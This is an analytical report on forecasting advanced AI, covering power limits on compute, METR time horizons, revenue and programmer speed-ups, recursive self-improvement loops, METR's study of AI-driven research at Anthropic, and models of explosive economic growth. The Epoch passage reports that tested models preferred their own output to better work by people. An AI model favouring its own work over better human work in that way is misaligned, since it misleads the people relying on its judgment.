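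The true share could be higher still. Todd checks his 4% against other estimates that are shares of generating capacity, the most that all power plants could produce together. American plants produce on average only about 40% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI's figures, so a constant load equal to 4% of capacity would use about 10% of the electricity they generate. The United States added 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, an average of 25 GW a year. That rate would be more than enough for one 6 GW cluster, but not for a tenfold expansion of the whole industry in two years.

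### Whether companies can buy their way past the limit

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI calculated that an H100 chip cost about $30,000, while building and running enough gas power for it would cost at most $6,000, or 20% as much. Epoch expected this figure to reach 40% by 2030 because the price of computing falls faster than its energy use, so each dollar spent on chips would buy equipment that needs twice as much power.

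A company could therefore afford to pay much more for electricity, and 80,000 Hours suggests it could pay two or three times the usual price. If power costs 40% as much as the chips, tripling its price raises the combined cost by 57%. The same budget would then buy about a third less computing power, equivalent to a four-month delay if compute grows fourfold a year.

AI companies can bring some power online sooner by paying more. They can build oversized onsite plants, buy batteries and outbid other buyers for turbines. A data centre might also get a grid connection earlier if it agreed to use less power whenever supplies ran short, which the IEA recommends. But before 2030, paying more mostly changes who gets the available equipment, because factories and transmission lines take too long to build. Each AI company also gains less by paying extra as more of them compete for the same turbines.

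Electricity is therefore unlikely to prevent a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, provided one company can combine several sites and is willing to pay more. It is still likely to slow growth in the industry's total computing power before then, as the IEA's projection implies. How much growth recovers in the early 2030s will depend partly on how many turbines, transformers and power lines companies order in the next year or two.

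## From more computing power to more capable AI, and AI that speeds up its own research

A company may well be able to train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, but nobody can calculate from that number what the model will be able to do. Researchers can predict fairly accurately how much better a larger language model will be at guessing the next word, but they have no formula that connects this improvement to the ability to write reliable software or run a research project.

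Benchmark scores measure AI ability a little more directly than computing power does. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many AI tests into one scale. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading models at 161 points and their progress at 15 points a year, and assumed that each tenfold rise in training compute adds the same number of points. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as Benjamin Todd estimates, 15 points a year means about 14 points for each tenfold rise, or 42 for a thousandfold one. A forecaster can therefore project a score for 2030, but no score marks the arrival of AGI. Epoch AI, which made the most detailed forecasts of training compute, holds that forecasters cannot tell from such trends when AGI will arrive.

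To predict a date, forecasters need a threshold that has meaning outside AI. Three common choices are how long a job takes a person, how much revenue a company earns, and how fast programmers work.

### Time horizons and the length of a job

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures them. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and usually takes the average time of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. Longer tasks are generally harder for AI, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

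P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, though its success rate can differ between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

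Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work, so METR also calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Under the formula above, this 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b), or a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1. For o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, the 50% horizon was 19 minutes and the 80% horizon was 3 minutes, about a sixth as long. METR has found very similar trends at both levels, so requiring more reliability delays the date at which models reach a given task length by a fixed period.

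The table starts from the 27 hours and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. It shows when AI would reach three thresholds if that pace continued and the 80% horizon stayed at a sixth of the 50% horizon. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Threshold | At 50% success | At 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
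| One working year | October 2028 | July 2029 |
| 125 working years | November 2030 | August 2031 |

The dates span four years, although every row uses the same data and growth rate. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It reported that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three years to one, both at 80% success, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, the new threshold alone brought his date forward by about six months.

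Errors in the human times matter much less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results after allowing for people who failed a task and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the present pace that equals only about four months of growth.

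A larger uncertainty is whether AI that can do METR's tasks can also do a job. METR chooses tasks that have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. It compares AI with people who are new to the project, like a recently hired contractor, and who work more slowly than experienced staff who know the background. METR found that AI did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. Horizons also differ widely between fields. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and use them for reinforcement learning.

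The internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* support the same conclusion. The tasks that AI completed 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google were far shorter than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If that gap keeps growing, the dates in the table will be too early even for programming.

### Revenue as a measure of what AI can do

Customers pay for AI only if it helps them, so revenue reflects some of the messy work that tests leave out. By autumn 2026, AI companies were earning about $100 billion a year. A common threshold is $10 trillion a year, close to a tenth of the world's current annual output. They could hardly earn that much unless their systems did a large share of all paid work.

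At threefold growth a year, revenue would take ln 100 / ln 3 = 4.2 years to rise a hundredfold, which gives a date around the end of 2030. Growth has recently been faster. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. A hundredfold rise would take 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth and two years at tenfold.

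Total revenue growth could accelerate without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been rising three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew at a rate closer to Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Sustaining that rate depends on a much larger Anthropic keeping up its earlier pace. The AI Futures Project doubts that it can, and assumes five- to sevenfold growth for the leading company.

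The project uses revenue to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. It found that the leading company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points, extended that relationship, and guessed how much the leading company would be earning when it reached the milestone. This method ties revenue to AI ability, but revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Competition from free models can push prices down even as AI improves. A company could also develop an automated coder and use it internally for months before selling access.

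### The speed-up that AI gives programmers

The AI Futures Project gives most weight to how much faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the project tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it grows exponentially. The waiting time is

doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that programmers were working twice as fast, and that the amount by which this speed-up exceeded 1 was doubling every five months. He also estimated that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

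Each of his three inputs is uncertain. The next table changes one at a time.

| Inputs | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Threshold of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

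The speed-up of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The two low figures come from the range METR found in a study of programmers. METR considered this range too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The threshold of 32 is the median in the project's full model. Kokotajlo chose a lower threshold because a company can still get its programming done with AI that is less efficient than people.

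The doubling time is the weakest of the three inputs. In Anthropic's surveys, the figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Its excess over 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the earlier trend. But the surveys are hard to compare, because the first figure is the median among heavy users of Anthropic's programming tool and the second is a different kind of average. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is partly a concession to colleagues who thought the true doubling time was longer.

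A reader of the August forecast questioned its threshold, asking how a speed-up for human programmers could show that a company no longer needed them. Suppose AI did 95% of the programming instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old pace. The work would go twenty times as fast, but the company would finish nothing without its programmers. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every programming task. That seems plausible, but the surveys of today's programmers contain little evidence about the last few per cent of the work.

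The project's three forecasters allowed for mistakes in the model. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which one of them, Brendan Halstead, lowered to 60% in his own forecast. Kokotajlo saw reason for somewhat more confidence because estimates based on time horizons, revenue and speed-ups had all given similar dates.

### When a research feedback loop runs away

None of these thresholds would make progress accelerate without limit. Forecasters who expect that to happen rely on a research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A simple equation for the loop is

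dA/dt = c · A^p

where A is the quality of AI software, c is a constant and p measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c · A^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. If p equals 1, the rate is constant and A grows exponentially. Only if p is above 1 does the growth rate rise with A, and the solution is then

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/(p−1))

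where A₀ is the starting value. The denominator reaches zero at time T, which equals 1 / ((p − 1) · r), where r is the growth rate at the start. The table begins with A = 1 and c = 1 a year.

| p | A after one year | A after five years | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12 | None |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | None |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | After 10 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | Formula has failed | After 2 years |
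| 2 | Infinite | Formula has failed | After 1 year |

The 1960 population law is the case p = 2. After one year, a loop with p = 1 and one with p = 1.1 differ by only 6%, although only the second has a singularity. Telling them apart early would require very accurate measurements of AI progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. One can give each stage an exponent. Let labour grow as A^s. With a fixed supply of chips for experiments, let effort grow as labour^α, where α is below 1 because extra researchers have to share the chips. Finally, let each improvement make the next one harder to find, so that the growth rate equals effort divided by A^β. Combining these gives

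p = 1 + α·s − β

The loop runs away only if α·s is greater than β. For example, if s = 1 and α = 0.5, then p is 1.2 when β is 0.3 and 0.9 when β is 0.6. A shortage of computing power for experiments lowers α, and β rises when new ideas become harder to find.

In reality, the supply of chips is growing too. If this growth multiplies research progress by a factor that rises at a steady rate k, the growth rate of A settles at k / (1 − p) for any p below 1. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.6 would then double the pace of progress without any runaway, so a doubled pace does not show that p is above 1. The doubled pace might also fade, because the growth rate of A falls in proportion to k, and growth in computing power may slow markedly from 2029 if chip factories cannot get enough lithography machines.

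Delays also matter because a company must train a new AI model before it can use most improvements in its research. The AI Futures Project added this step to its forecasting model in August. If every improvement takes some minimum time to feed back into research, A stays finite at every date even when p is above 1, though progress could still become extremely fast.

### METR's study of Anthropic

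The most detailed evidence on AI speeding up its own research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal records of test scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, headcount and AI use.

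Their main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on clearly specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the pace had actually increased by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The result depends on which models the calculation includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential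 RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone also fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Only the unreleased models rule this out, and outsiders cannot test them.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI contributed mostly by assisting human researchers, but METR saw some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

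Staff thought the benefit was much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. If everyone's research labour had really risen twelvefold while AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, the α in the formula for p would be only about 0.2. More likely, the difference comes partly from exaggeration and partly from time spent waiting for experiments. Either way, forecasts of progress should not use the employees' figures directly.

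METR found no bottleneck that seemed likely to stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final assessment. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the view that extra research labour is almost useless without extra chips. A shortage of computing power could still limit progress at higher speeds, and some new algorithms may work only in larger models. He also notes that part of the acceleration came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

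Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR depends on companies' permission for such access, which critics see as a threat to its independence.

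METR publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged that they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. It also said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. Only people with access to the removed evidence can tell whether METR's estimate is right.

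### What a doubled pace implies for the date

In the equation for the loop, if p is above 1, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. Suppose AI had no effect on the speed of progress a year ago and now makes progress a times as fast. The time left is then 1 / (a − 1) years for any such p.

| Total speed-up found by METR | Part due to AI, at 80% | Time left | Date of the singularity |
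|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 4.2 years | Early 2031 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.4 years | Spring 2028 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.6 years | Mid-2027 |

These dates apply only if the loop is hyperbolic, and one year of acceleration is not enough to show that it is. If p is below 1, there is no such date. METR's range of plausible speed-ups alone spreads the dates over more than three years.

Lifland and colleagues also used METR's results to calculate that AI had produced a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the version of their model with the fastest progress had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They then tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

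| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

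Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The first four methods leave out any further acceleration caused by AI. The full model includes it, which is one reason its date is early. Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring the speed-up in the model's runs to have been 1.2-fold in May. This moved the date later, because the loop had to grow more slowly in those runs than in most of the runs that matched the November figure.

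Barring a deliberate slowdown, all of them thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030. The report was the largest single influence on the change, although most of its evidence remains secret. Most of the methods in the table also use data from Anthropic, so any error in that data would affect all of those methods.

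Mowshowitz accepted the evidence of acceleration but thought some forecasters were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Assuming nobody slowed development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Evidence from Google and Epoch AI

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment.

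Google's leaders gave a different account. Co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, according to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI was already speeding up training and releases. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

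Progress at Google may have sped up after the October analysis, or its leaders may have used the term to mean any useful help from AI. Until Google publishes a newer measurement, the October finding deserves more weight because it compares progress over time. It also shows that a company can hand most of its programming to AI without a measurable change in how fast its models improve. Coding is only part of AI research, and the speed-up at Anthropic may depend on how its researchers choose and run experiments.

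Epoch AI tested those wider skills in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two of Anthropic's models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two had almost the same ECI score, so a forecast based on that index would have predicted similar results for both.

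In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are failures of research taste, a skill in which Lifland and colleagues extrapolated recent progress to 2027. In August, Halstead had cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but those tests used questions with checkable answers. Epoch's tasks were closer to ordinary research, where there is no known answer to check against.

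Such weaknesses could limit the loop even if AI did everything else instantly. If people still need a tenth of a project's original time to choose questions and judge results, research can go at most ten times as fast until AI can do that part too.

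## Economic growth: whether output could break from its trend by 2030

Even if AI sped up its own research, the wider economy might keep growing at its usual pace. Economists who study whether growth could break from its trend often use the threshold of "explosive growth", which means world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30% a year the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with 23 years at 3%.

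### Why income in the leading countries grows at about 2% a year

Income per person in the technologically leading countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) attributes this steadiness to two offsetting trends. The number of researchers has grown exponentially, but each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research effort than the last.

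Economic growth sped up until about 1880, when the loop Kremer described between output, population and inventions began to break down. AI could restore the loop if it can do people's work, because more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output.

### What happens when labour can be built

A standard production function shows the difference this would make:

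Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers and K is capital, such as buildings and machines. With a fixed number of workers, doubling capital raises output by only 23%, because each worker can use only so many machines, so adding capital alone cannot sustain growth. If investment can also double the number of workers, output doubles too, and doubling it again is no harder.

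Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculated how fast such an economy would grow with no improvement in technology at all. They used American figures of 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. Their result implies a growth rate of roughly

0.3 · s · (150,000 / c)^0.7

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work. They took the human brain to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. With a saving rate of 20%, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 10^0.7, or 30% a year.

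The result is most sensitive to the cost of each AI worker. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is also a credible estimate, each AI worker costs $150,000 and growth falls to 6%. If chip prices halve every two and a half years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite, they would offset that higher cost in about eight years. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of robots and the rise in chip prices that such high demand would cause.

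If AI workers also do research, technology improves as the economy grows, and growth can become hyperbolic. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that 1% more research effort eventually raises American productivity by 0.32%. Growth would then accelerate if a 1% increase in all the other inputs people can build, including AI workers, raised output by more than 0.68%.

They considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and slow investment, and found none decisive. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities cover under 2% of habitable land, so neither energy nor land would stop the first hundredfold rise in output. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They report that Davidson, in his study, tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century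 if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

Neither estimate supports a date of 2030. Davidson wrote that he would give more weight to the steady modern trend when forecasting the near future, because the recent data are better, and more to the long acceleration of world output when forecasting distant dates. In the most comprehensive survey he found, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey did not ask them to consider advanced AI, so their answers show only that they expected the usual trend to continue.

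### Why the slowest task can govern growth

Suppose a worker spends four hours of an eight-hour day on tasks that AI makes ten times faster. Those tasks now take 24 minutes, so a day's work takes 4.4 hours and output rises to about 1.8 times its previous level. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, output would only double.

Growth also slows as AI improves. If AI doubled the speed of the automated half every year, the worker's output would grow by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second, 11% in the third and 6% in the fourth. By then the worker would spend almost all their time on the tasks that AI had not automated.

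The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to whole economies in 2018. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, AI that automates research could in theory produce a finite-time singularity, but a few essential tasks that resist improvement can limit growth even when automation is nearly complete. Michael Kremer developed a related theory named after O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses this theory to argue that growth will depend less on how fast AI improves than on what else holds the economy back.

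How tightly the slow tasks bind depends on whether more of one task can make up for less of another. Erdil and Besiroglu measure this with a number ρ, which is below zero when tasks need one another and becomes more negative as substitution gets harder. If AI does its share of tasks at almost no cost, and all other resources move to the remaining share f, output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

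The table applies the formula to several values. Fixed proportions, in the last column, mean that no task can replace any other.

| Share of tasks AI cannot do | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 50% | 5.8-fold | 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 25% | 34-fold | 16-fold | 8-fold | 4-fold |
| 10% | 350-fold | 100-fold | 32-fold | 10-fold |

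Erdil and Besiroglu consider values below −2 unlikely. They base this on how easily American firms have replaced workers with machines, but that may be a poor guide to how easily AI's output can make up for work that only people can do.

The speed of automation matters as much as its extent, because a hundredfold rise in output is explosive only if it happens within about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the widest plausible gap in training compute between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation is about ten billionfold. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, as Benjamin Todd estimates, closing that gap would take more than nine years. Growth would also come late in the process, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks. The bottleneck argument is therefore stronger against explosive growth by 2030 than against explosive growth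 later.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines these pieces in one model. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute and let AI do a larger share of tasks. Output rises, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Users can change the compute needed for full automation, the gap in compute between automating the first tasks and the last, and ρ, which Epoch sets at −0.65 by default.

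With Epoch's default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). The formula for bottlenecks helps explain the first result. When ρ is −0.65, automating 30% of tasks makes output about 2.5 times as large, which is growth of 20% a year if spread over five years. With fixed proportions, growth over those five years would be only 7% a year.

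In the default run, the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They added three factors that slow growth: companies that capture little of the benefit of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who cannot move to new tasks. With these factors included, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

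GATE's early dates depend on enormous investment. The model sets spending at the level that is best for society as a whole, which for 2025 came to $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Adding the first two drags lowered the share only to about 15%. The largest cloud companies' planned investment in AI for 2026 is less than 1% of world output. Epoch AI also acknowledges in *Announcing GATE* that the model lets software replace all human labour without robots. However, GATE leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster. The model is more useful for estimating how much growth a given amount of automation might bring than for predicting when that growth will happen.

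Other economists' models give far smaller effects. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists an OECD estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, compared with 30 points in Epoch's entry.

### Falling prices and limited demand

The Australian economist John Quiggin argues that economic growth is limited by what people want to buy. In October, Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, republished an argument from his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book because he thought it applied to the current debate about AI. In the original review, *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)*, Quiggin (2005) considers what happens to the economy as computing becomes almost free.

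The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the amount people buy rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of computing falls to a hundredth of its current level.

| Elasticity | Amount bought | Total spending on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | A tenth of the present level |
| 1 | 100 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 10 times the present level |

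If the elasticity is below one, computing shrinks as a share of the economy however fast it improves, and its contribution to growth fades. If it is above one, computing's share rises and the economy's growth rate moves closer to computing's own. Steady growth of about 3% continues only if the elasticity stays very close to one, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge. He pointed to telecommunications, where technical progress jumped from 4% or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990, once networks became digital.

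In 2005, Quiggin thought the elasticity was slightly above one. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he wrote that computing's share of the economy had stayed roughly constant for decades. He thought AI was somewhat more likely to transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, than to take over the economy, but added that nobody could tell for sure.

AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold a year while the price of a given level of ability has fallen. This would suggest an elasticity of demand well above one if the products had stayed the same, but they also improved, so the figures do not show how much more customers would buy if only the price fell. Demand may also change abruptly once AI can do a whole job, because employers could then choose between buying AI and paying a salary.

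Data from a longer period support the lower elasticity. William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) examined 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose relative prices fell fastest tended to take a shrinking share of spending, so consumers generally shifted their money towards products that improved more slowly.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

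Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, used "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth rise rapidly. He concluded that consumer demand could speed up growth, but that growth could become unbounded only if computers and software could easily replace labour and other inputs in production.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which Nordhaus held labour constant, made capital 10% more productive each year and set the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital at 1.25. Growth accelerated although the rate of innovation stayed constant, because production shifted towards the input that was improving.

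He then listed six signs that should appear in real data if the economy were on such a path:

- capital replaces labour easily;
- productivity growth rises;
- capital takes a growing share of income;
- capital grows faster than output;
- computers and software make up a growing share of capital;
- more productivity growth goes unrecorded in official statistics.

Four of the six had the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI, so the result provides little evidence about a sudden change in what machines can do. Signs of a singularity can also develop slowly. With his elasticity of 1.25, if effective capital per worker grew by 20% a year, capital's share of income would take about 19 years to rise from a third to a half.

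### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, now updates 12 American indicators every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's signs: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops two others because they are hard to measure, and the ratio of capital to output because that ratio could fall in a boom driven by machines if each unit of capital produced more.

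For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They simulate the values that could have followed if the trend had gone flat in 2010, then compare the latest one-year average with the simulations. An average at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of an economic transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against one. The table shows the readings of 1 July 2026.

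| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; growth in electricity generation; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research assets |
| Neutral | Growth in output; two measures of productivity growth; growth in energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
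| Against | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists two strong, three mild and seven neutral readings for May. Real interest rates have since moved from neutral to mild. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

Six of the 12 indicators lie at or above the 80th percentile, compared with the two or three expected by chance, but several of the six measure overlapping things. The two in the strong category were already rising long before modern AI, and because the simulations hold each trend flat from 2010, an indicator can reach that category just by continuing to rise as before. Growth in output and productivity, the indicators that would define an economic boom, show no break.

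### How long a new ability takes to reach the statistics

Companies need time to reorganise their work around a new technology, and they may spend heavily before output rises. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He thought the economy was starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI, but cautioned that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm a trend. In July, productivity growth was still neutral on his lab's tracker.

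Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports a survey in which, on balance, only 4% of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years. This figure leaves out firms that already use AI and may come to use far more of it, which could affect output more than new adoption.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding but expect "long and variable lags" before growth responds. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years would require five things at once:

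- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
- Someone can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

They consider 4% to 5% a year a more reasonable baseline, which would still double output in about 15 years. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Even Anthropic's most extreme published scenario has growth of 15.4%, about half the threshold for explosive growth, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026).

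Output data could provide evidence against an economic break in 2030 before that year arrives. For world growth to rise smoothly from 3% in 2026 to 30% in 2030, it would have to reach about 5% in 2027, 9% in 2028 and 17% in 2029. If the figures for 2028, available in 2029, still showed growth of around 3%, growth could reach 30% in 2030 only through a sudden jump. Such a jump is possible in theory, since most of the growth in the bottleneck models comes at the end of automation, but companies would have to build the chips, robots and factories within about a year.

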